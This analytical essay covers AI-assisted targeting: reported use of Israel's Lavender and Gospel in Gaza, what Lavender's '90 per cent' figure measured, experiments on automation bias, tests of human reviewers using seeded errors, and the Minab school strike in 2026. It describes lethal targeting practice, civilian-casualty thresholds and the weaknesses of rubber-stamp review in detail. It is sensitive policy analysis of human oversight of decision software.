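+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that the army used to create sometimes 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that the Gospel produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 war.

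A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person would look over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Someone who had worked in the army's target-production unit said there was no time to look deeply into a target.

The number of targets alone doesn't explain a review that lasts a few seconds. Half an hour on each of 430 targets would take 215 hours of work a day, or about 27 analysts on eight-hour shifts, and Kochavi said that the unit had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Many of them had other work, and a proper check might take much longer than half an hour.

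The army also reportedly sorted attacks by a number that looks much like a threshold. Target files included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, and an order of "Collateral Damage 5" authorised staff to strike any target whose file gave five or fewer. Like a score, this saves time, but it also removes the judgement that the rule of proportionality requires for each attack about whether the target is worth the expected civilian deaths.

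### What six officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war. The magazine doesn't name them, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the magazine's report.

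The officers said that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army had bombed in their homes, and officers built each case by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Four of the officers said that, at its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them junior.

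About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours.

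B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, and said that as a human he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check can't detect men flagged by mistake, such as a civil defence worker, a militant's brother or a man using a militant's old phone. In the invented province, if a tenth of the wrong flags at the low threshold were women, the check would raise the precision from 31 to 33 per cent.

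He also said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. If that is true, the army was adding the people against whom it had the weakest evidence because it had run out of better-supported targets.

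Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort judgement and the software applies the same rule to everyone. But it only supports letting the software rank people. People still chose the threshold and the definition, and they were in the same war and under the same pressure as the soldiers.

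Another officer argued that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and that a junior militant wasn't worth the effort. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or a little over two weeks for 100 analysts working twelve-hour shifts. The older procedure probably took much longer per person, so the army could not have applied it to the whole list at the pace it wanted, but it could have attacked fewer people. The shortage of time came partly from the war and partly from the decision to make every junior member a target at once.

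Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. On several occasions it approved more than 100 for a senior commander. One officer told the Guardian's partners that the limit "went up and down" and was once as low as five.

These limits mean that a mistake in identification can kill many more people. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes at 90 per cent precision, with a limit of 15 other deaths per strike. It kills 90 militants and 10 men it wrongly marked as militants, and the limit allows up to 1,500 other deaths. As many as 150 of those would come from the ten strikes that had no military target. The numbers could be lower, because the limit is a maximum, or higher, because, according to the officers, nobody knew exactly how many people were in a building.

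Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some cases and definitely not in others, so an army can't set one acceptable number for a whole category of targets.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF denies most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that its analysts must independently verify each target. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

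According to a longer statement from June 2024 (IDF, 2024), a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian questions. The IDF says that someone must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike separately, and that neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". In the latest version of the statement, updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF still calls the central media claims "completely false".

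Much of both accounts could be true, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Armies often have good rules that busy units don't follow. But the accounts conflict on some points. +972 Magazine reports that superiors formally allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence. If so, the superiors had suspended the rule, and the units weren't merely neglecting it.

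The claim that the army doesn't try to predict who is a militant also seems to conflict with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The army had used that system in 2021. The magazine infers that it resembled Lavender, but the lecture doesn't show that they are the same system.

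Statements about the Gospel also seem to conflict. In November 2023 an IDF spokesperson said that it allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", whereas the later statement says that the tools can't generate targets on their own. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The statements could both be true if analysts produce the targets with the tools' help, in which case the main question is how much the analysts contribute.

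The IDF's statement specifies who judges and in what order, which is more than many policies do. It doesn't give the time an analyst spends on each target, the error rate of either tool or the share of suggestions analysts reject. The rejection rate would be particularly useful. If analysts had rejected a third of Lavender's suggestions, the officers' account would be unlikely to describe normal practice. If they had rejected one in a thousand, the IDF's description of independent review would be hard to believe.

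Outside assessors have had to work without those figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but warned that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Testing that claim would require comparing similar strikes with and without the tools.

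A yearbook article from the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) describes the systems more cautiously than the six officers did. It says the systems reportedly help create target profiles, which the military then analyses before potentially striking. This description is consistent with either a 20-second check or a thorough one.

### What "90 per cent accurate" measured

The figure of 90 per cent seems to settle how good Lavender was, but "accuracy" can refer to several different measurements. At the low threshold, the software in the invented province could have any of these accuracy figures:

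| People whom the tester checks | Share that the software gets right |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the province | 99% |
| Equal numbers of members and non-members | 94.5% |
| Known members only | 90% |
| People whom the software flagged | 31% |

Accuracy is the least useful of the figures, though it looks the most impressive. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.5 per cent of the people in the province, because that share of them aren't members.

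By the officers' account, the Israeli sample came from people Lavender had selected, so the 90 per cent figure measured precision, which is the right measure for someone deciding whether to trust a flag. Precision that high is also much more plausible for Lavender than for SKYNET, because the base rate in Gaza was far higher. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people were flagged wrongly, Lavender's false-positive rate was about 0.16 per cent, almost the same as the rate that would have given the NSA 99,000 wrong flags.

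The size of the sample isn't a great problem either. If the staff checked 300 people, sampling error would leave the true error rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. But a precision figure applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. If the army later lowered the threshold, as B. said it did, the 90 per cent no longer applied, and it would have been most misleading about the people added by the change.

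It is much less clear what the staff checked the sample against. If they used the same files that had supplied Lavender's data, their check would have relied on the same mistakes. It would have had the same weakness as the NSA's comparison with phones already under surveillance.

The sample's result also depends on who counted as a member. +972 Magazine says the sample tested people's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere it describes the remaining 10 per cent as people who weren't in the military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted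 a flagged rescue worker as a correct identification.

Even a strict definition would not have prevented every mistake. The Lieber Institute points out in a later legal analysis that communication patterns, names and second-hand devices can link a civilian to a militant by coincidence.

The published numbers allow a rough test of whether 90 per cent precision was possible. Before the war, according to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If Lavender had marked all of them, they would have made up 68 to 81 per cent of a list of 37,000. A precision of 90 per cent would require about 33,300 real militants on the list. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the pre-war estimates may have been too low. The peak list may also have come from a lower threshold than the sample did, or the staff may have counted people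 who worked for Hamas but didn't fight for it.

The staff could have ruled out that last explanation with a spreadsheet of a few hundred lines. For each person in the sample, they would have recorded his armed unit and a source for his membership other than the data used to score him.

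## Testing whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The staff who checked the sample of Lavender's output were measuring the software, but an army also has to measure its reviewers to learn whether human review adds anything. Most of the evidence on how people handle a machine's mistakes comes from experiments, and it is more mixed than the usual warnings about automation bias suggest.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

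In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's in pictures. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

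People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these rates don't show which people the advice misled.

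The practice rounds had no time limit, and participants learned after each one whether they were right. They still averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. This is a reason not to judge reviewers against an imaginary person who makes no mistakes.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. This time the researchers looked at rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and a careful person could have seen the error in the picture. The public switched to the wrong answer in 18.2 per cent of these rounds and the cadets in 8.3 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

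Both figures probably understate the effect of bad advice, because they seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw the advice. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If each group's initial answers were right as often in the real rounds as in practice, then about 35 per cent of the public participants who had the right answer gave it up, compared with about 11 per cent of the cadets.

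The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results but can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs.

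Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. This figure is doubtful because, judging by the sample sizes, it includes participants who kept an answer that already agreed with the algorithm. If it were accurate, distrust would be a far bigger problem than overtrust.

### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the software

The largest experiments with military staff used a replica of a real targeting system. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software.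 The gap was widest when the strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But the experiments apparently measured how willing people were to approve strikes, and a reviewer can distrust software without being able to tell when it is wrong. The extra detail made people more willing to approve, which helps only if the recommendations should be approved.

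The participants also had no superior demanding more targets. That may be why their caution is so different from the 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such reviews were probably wrong.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. The cadets watched short films of a stranger with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly affected the cadets' decisions. The cadets may have ignored all the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong.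 A study of this size could also easily miss a moderate effect.

The object the stranger was holding mattered much more. In the clearer version of one set of films, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera, which means they usually shot him even then. Ignoring the software protected the cadets from its mistakes, but they still made their own, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

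### The Patriot accidents and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly apparently wasn't working. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

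Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice favoured the automatic settings, which made it easier for that error to end in an accident. Kahn and colleagues distinguish operators' bias from the effect of an army's procedures. If those procedures tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, people will die by mistake even if no operator is biased.

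In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A standing order to distrust the computer might have saved the three airmen in 2003, but it would not have saved the airliner's passengers. An army therefore needs to know how often its reviewers reject correct output as well as how often they accept errors.

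### When review helps and when it harms

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

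Which of the two was better made a large difference. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on the people by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, show both patterns:

| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
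| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the software's. An analyst who can look up the cloth merchant's customs papers is like the bird-watchers, because she has information that the detector lacks. If she sees only the phone records that the detector has already analysed, her review could easily make the list worse.

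Most of those experiments predate modern language models, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments on generative AI, from 420 eligible papers. The results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though the second figure is based on less than a tenth of the comparisons. Results improved when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These averages cover tasks ranging from writing to diagnosis, and the agents' errors could have affected them, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

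In one study, doctors gained little from access to a language model that scored higher than they did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those who could consult the model scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

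Bad advice can do far more damage than that. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

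Results like these may not apply equally to everyone. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the task, while the other four all used experts doing something close to their real work. The radiologists were experts too, so expertise alone does not prevent the bias, but an army should be wary of using results from online workers to predict how its analysts will behave.

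### Explanations, training and a first judgement

Armies often propose to improve review by adding explanations to the software's output. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in experiments where the AI's output included an explanation, but they caution that other features of those experiments might account for this.

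The average doesn't show the difference between explanations that give people something to check and explanations that present a case for a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong and showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, the odds that a rater answered correctly were about half what they were without help. When it left out its verdict, raters did not do significantly worse than alone.

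*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they saw sources or when they saw explanations that contradicted themselves. For the courier phone, this suggests showing the analyst the trips, the calls and the shop licence before any summary that concludes the man is a courier.

Confidence scores have a similar drawback. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw a wrong verdict along with the AI's confidence in it did worse than raters with no help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores and training as inconsistent.

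A 20-hour course on AI didn't fully protect 44 physicians from errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that researchers gave some of them suggestions with serious errors planted in them, and that these physicians scored significantly lower than colleagues who received error-free suggestions. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent did so. The trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so it can't show whether the course helped.

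A simpler improvement is to make rejecting a flag no harder than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

Another proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. All participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. Because no one skipped this step, the experiments can't show whether it reduced mistakes. The evidence on related methods is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers used different prompts to get writers to question an AI's plan. How often the writers missed the plan's errors varied between prompts, but most of the differences could have been due to chance.

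A first judgement is still worth requiring, because it gives the army a record of when the software changed somebody's mind and whether the change was for the better. That judgement is hard to make independent, though, because even if the unit hides the score, the analyst knows that the software selected the file. Mixing in files of people the software didn't flag would remove that hint, but it would also give analysts more files to read.

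### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do more harm than good. People can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, he argued, but the promise that they will makes officials and the public more willing to accept a flawed algorithm. An agency can then adopt software it could not otherwise have justified, and avoid accountability when the software harms someone.

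The later experiments support part of this. The radiologists would have been a poor safeguard against bad software, and a hospital would have been wrong to cite their review as a reason to buy it. But the West Point cadets resisted most of the bad advice, and child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Some reviewers do catch errors, so one group's performance is weak evidence of how another will perform.

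Green's remedy allows for this. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. Agencies are most likely to have figures on how often reviewers reject an algorithm's recommendation, but those figures don't show whether the oversight works.

### Two reviewers who each reject 25 flags

Suppose two analysts review the same 100 flags, 30 of which are wrong, and each rejects 25. Both have an override rate, the share of flags they reject, of 25 per cent. The first analyst reads the files and catches 18 of the wrong flags. The second rejects every fourth flag without reading the file. Because 30 per cent of all the flags are wrong, about 30 per cent of the 25 he rejects will be wrong, so he will catch about 7 or 8.

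| | Reads the files | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 30 | 18 | 7 or 8 |
| Right flags rejected, out of 70 | 7 | 17 or 18 |
| Flags approved | 75 | 75 |
| Share of approved flags that are right | 84% | 70% |

The second analyst has rejected 17 or 18 good flags without improving the list. Luck does not plausibly explain the first analyst's result, since someone rejecting 25 flags at random would rarely catch more than 11 wrong ones. Reporting only the override rate would make the two analysts look equally independent of the software. A high rate can come from carelessness, and a low one is reasonable if the software is nearly always right.

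*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) shows how to combine the two rejection rates into one score, called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals:

d′ = z(share of wrong flags rejected) − z(share of right flags rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. The first analyst rejects 60 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones, so her d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. The second analyst's d′ is zero, the same as if he rejected flags at random, whether half of them or nine-tenths. If someone catches every error, the formula gives infinity, so testers usually add half a case to each count of rejected flags and one case to each total.

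A lenient reviewer who rejects only flagrant mistakes and a strict one who rejects anything doubtful can have the same d′. A test should therefore also measure how much doubt a reviewer needs before she rejects a flag. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that software that recommends an answer can shift this threshold even when people's accuracy stays the same.

How strict an analyst should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a commander considers it ten times as bad to kill a merchant as to let a courier go, and takes nothing else into account. The analyst should then approve a flag only if she is at least 91 per cent sure it is right, which means odds of about ten to one that the target is a courier. Only 84 per cent of the first analyst's approvals are right, so she is too lenient by that standard. The law may require more than this calculation does, and the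 figure of ten is a moral judgement that the commander should have to defend.

### Seeding known errors

The table requires someone to know which flags are wrong. In a real queue, usually nobody knows, so a tester can add cases whose answers she knows. A seeded error is a wrong flag placed among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports use the same idea when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

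In the courier unit, an officer from outside could run the test as follows:

1. She collects phones whose owners investigators have identified from evidence other than phone records. Some belong to merchants and reporters whom the detector wrongly flagged, and others to real couriers. Without the couriers, an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
2. She puts these cases into the ordinary queue, in the ordinary format, and keeps the answers to herself. She also makes sure that nobody can act on a test case, since an analyst who fails the test has just approved an attack on an innocent man.
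3. She assigns the cases at random to different time limits, such as two, ten and thirty minutes.
4. For each analyst and time limit, she counts right flags approved, right flags rejected, wrong flags approved and wrong flags rejected.
5. She has equally skilled analysts judge the same files without the score or the software's summary, to find out how often people are wrong unaided.

The time limits measure how much haste reduces the analysts' ability to catch errors. If analysts catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags in thirty minutes but only 30 per cent in two minutes, a commander who wants the list sooner can see how many more innocent people it will contain. The final step shows whether the software's score helps the analysts or misleads them. If they catch fewer wrongly flagged merchants with the score than without it, hiding the score is a better remedy than adding a second reviewer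 who also sees it.

The number of seeded errors limits what the officer can conclude. Suppose an analyst catches all 60 of them. If her true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent, and a higher miss rate would make it even less likely. The officer can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the analyst's miss rate is below about 5 per cent, but not that it is zero.

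If an analyst catches every seeded error, the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors. To show that an analyst misses less than 1 per cent, the officer would need to seed about 300 errors, and the analyst would have to catch them all. If the analyst missed 3 of the 60, her true miss rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

At the low threshold in the invented province, the software wrongly flagged 9,950 people, so reviewers who missed only 5 per cent of its errors would still approve almost 500 of those flags.

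Pooling results can also hide a bad reviewer. If ten analysts each catch all six of their seeded errors, the unit has caught all 60, but the test rules out only miss rates above about 39 per cent for any one analyst. A proper test of one analyst, with 60 seeded errors, takes 75 working days if she reviews 16 cases a day and one in twenty is a seeded error.

The officer could go faster by seeding more errors, but that might change how the analyst behaves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who sees a wrong flag every few minutes may stay more alert than she would if the software failed once a month. The test would then overstate how well she catches the rare errors of a good system.

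### Errors that the test can't include

Seeded errors come from mistakes that somebody discovered. If a missile kills a merchant and the assessment team records him as a courier, his file will never become a test case, or it will become one with the wrong answer. The mistakes in the test are therefore likely to be easier to detect than the ones that still go undetected in practice. The officer can invent harder cases, but only with kinds of error she has thought of.

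Analysts may also recognise the test, for example because an invented merchant's file is too tidy or the case mentions a road that closed last year. They may then take more care than they would at the end of an ordinary night shift. The officer can compare how long they spend on seeded and real cases, and she should discount the results if the seeded ones take noticeably longer. She can also ask them afterwards which cases they thought were tests.

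Some flags may have no agreed answer to put in the key. Investigators can establish that a man carried a letter but not what he knew about its contents, and lawyers may disagree about whether carrying it made him a target. The officer could have several experts judge such a file separately and report how often they agree, but experts who have the same training and read the same reports may agree only because they share a mistake.

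The definition of a courier limits the test in the same way. An analyst could catch all 60 merchants and still approve an attack on a man who carries only family letters, because the officer who wrote the answers counted him as a courier too.

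## Investigating a review that failed: the school strike in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Armies often don't learn that they chose the wrong target, but this mistake was in the news within days. Reporters have since traced it through many of the people who could have taken the school off the target list.

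US intelligence had classed the building as a naval facility, and nobody updated the record after it became a school. No published account suggests that a machine-discovered pattern led to the strike. But someone reviewing an old record has to judge whether it is relevant, just as someone reviewing a machine's flag does. In this case, the question was whether the building's past use showed anything about its use in 2026.

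### The deaths and the American role

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iran's ambassador to the UN gave a total of 175, which Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* repeated. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) gave a total of about 165.

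Later counts are lower. An Airwars (2026) assessment updated in October found at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission also counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The later figures probably deserve more weight, because their compilers had months to check the early reports.

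The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong and mostly public. The Intercept (2026) describes a video in which a cruise missile strikes the naval base next door while smoke rises from the school. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided munitions hit the school, rather than stray missiles. This means the error was in the choice of target.

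President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Airwars found that by June the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians there.

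The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Reuters had reported on 5 March that an initial internal investigation found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back a nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

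Most of what the public knows about the review inside the Pentagon therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own office or shift blame to another.

### A naval building becomes a school

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. TIME (2026) reported that its pupils were children from military families and local children whose parents were attracted by the low fees.

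The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike. Satellite pictures suggest that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

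The Pentagon has said that the school was inside an active military base. A resident of Minab told PBS that this was a lie, and the satellite pictures support the resident's account. Even if the Pentagon were right, its reviewers still needed to know what the school building was for, because the missiles hit the building itself.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019, more than six years before the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The analyst had done the reviewer's job, but commanders never received the information and the people choosing targets couldn't see it.

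The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's audit agency had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old.

According to the same report, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. They could have discovered the school by comparing a current satellite picture with an old one or by searching for the address online. The published accounts don't establish whether they tried either check. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both the old database and its replacement, didn't address them directly and said its analysts' work was thorough.

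The reports also disagree about the age of the imagery. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. An image from that year should have shown the playground, so the reviewers would have overlooked a visible sign of the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, mentions imagery from 2013 and 2016. Those images may have been taken before the dividing walls were complete, so if the reviewers had nothing newer, even a careful person could have missed the change. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing the dates of the images in the target file.

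Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting declined as a career during the military's two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. If he is right, the shortage of skilled reviewers began long before the Trump administration's cuts.

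### The weeks before the war

Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, and in the weeks before the war they reportedly added hundreds of locations. It isn't clear whether the school was among them or had been listed earlier. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) said the school was on "the lists of verified targets". If that is right, somebody had marked the target as verified without establishing what the building was now used for.

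Commanders had another chance to catch the error. CNN reported in July, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. They stated that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists.

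This and the story of the lost note can both be true. The analyst's note recorded specific changes at this building, and the commanders never saw it. By CNN's account, they did see the warnings, but learned from them only that the information was old. That gave them a reason to have somebody check whether the building was military.

How serious it was to bypass the warnings depends partly on how many targets had them. If only a few dozen did, rechecking them would have been easy. If nearly every target had a warning, commanders couldn't have used the warnings to pick out the bad targets, and would have had to recheck the whole list or attack fewer places. The New Arab's account suggests that the backlog was large, because analysts couldn't update everything in time.

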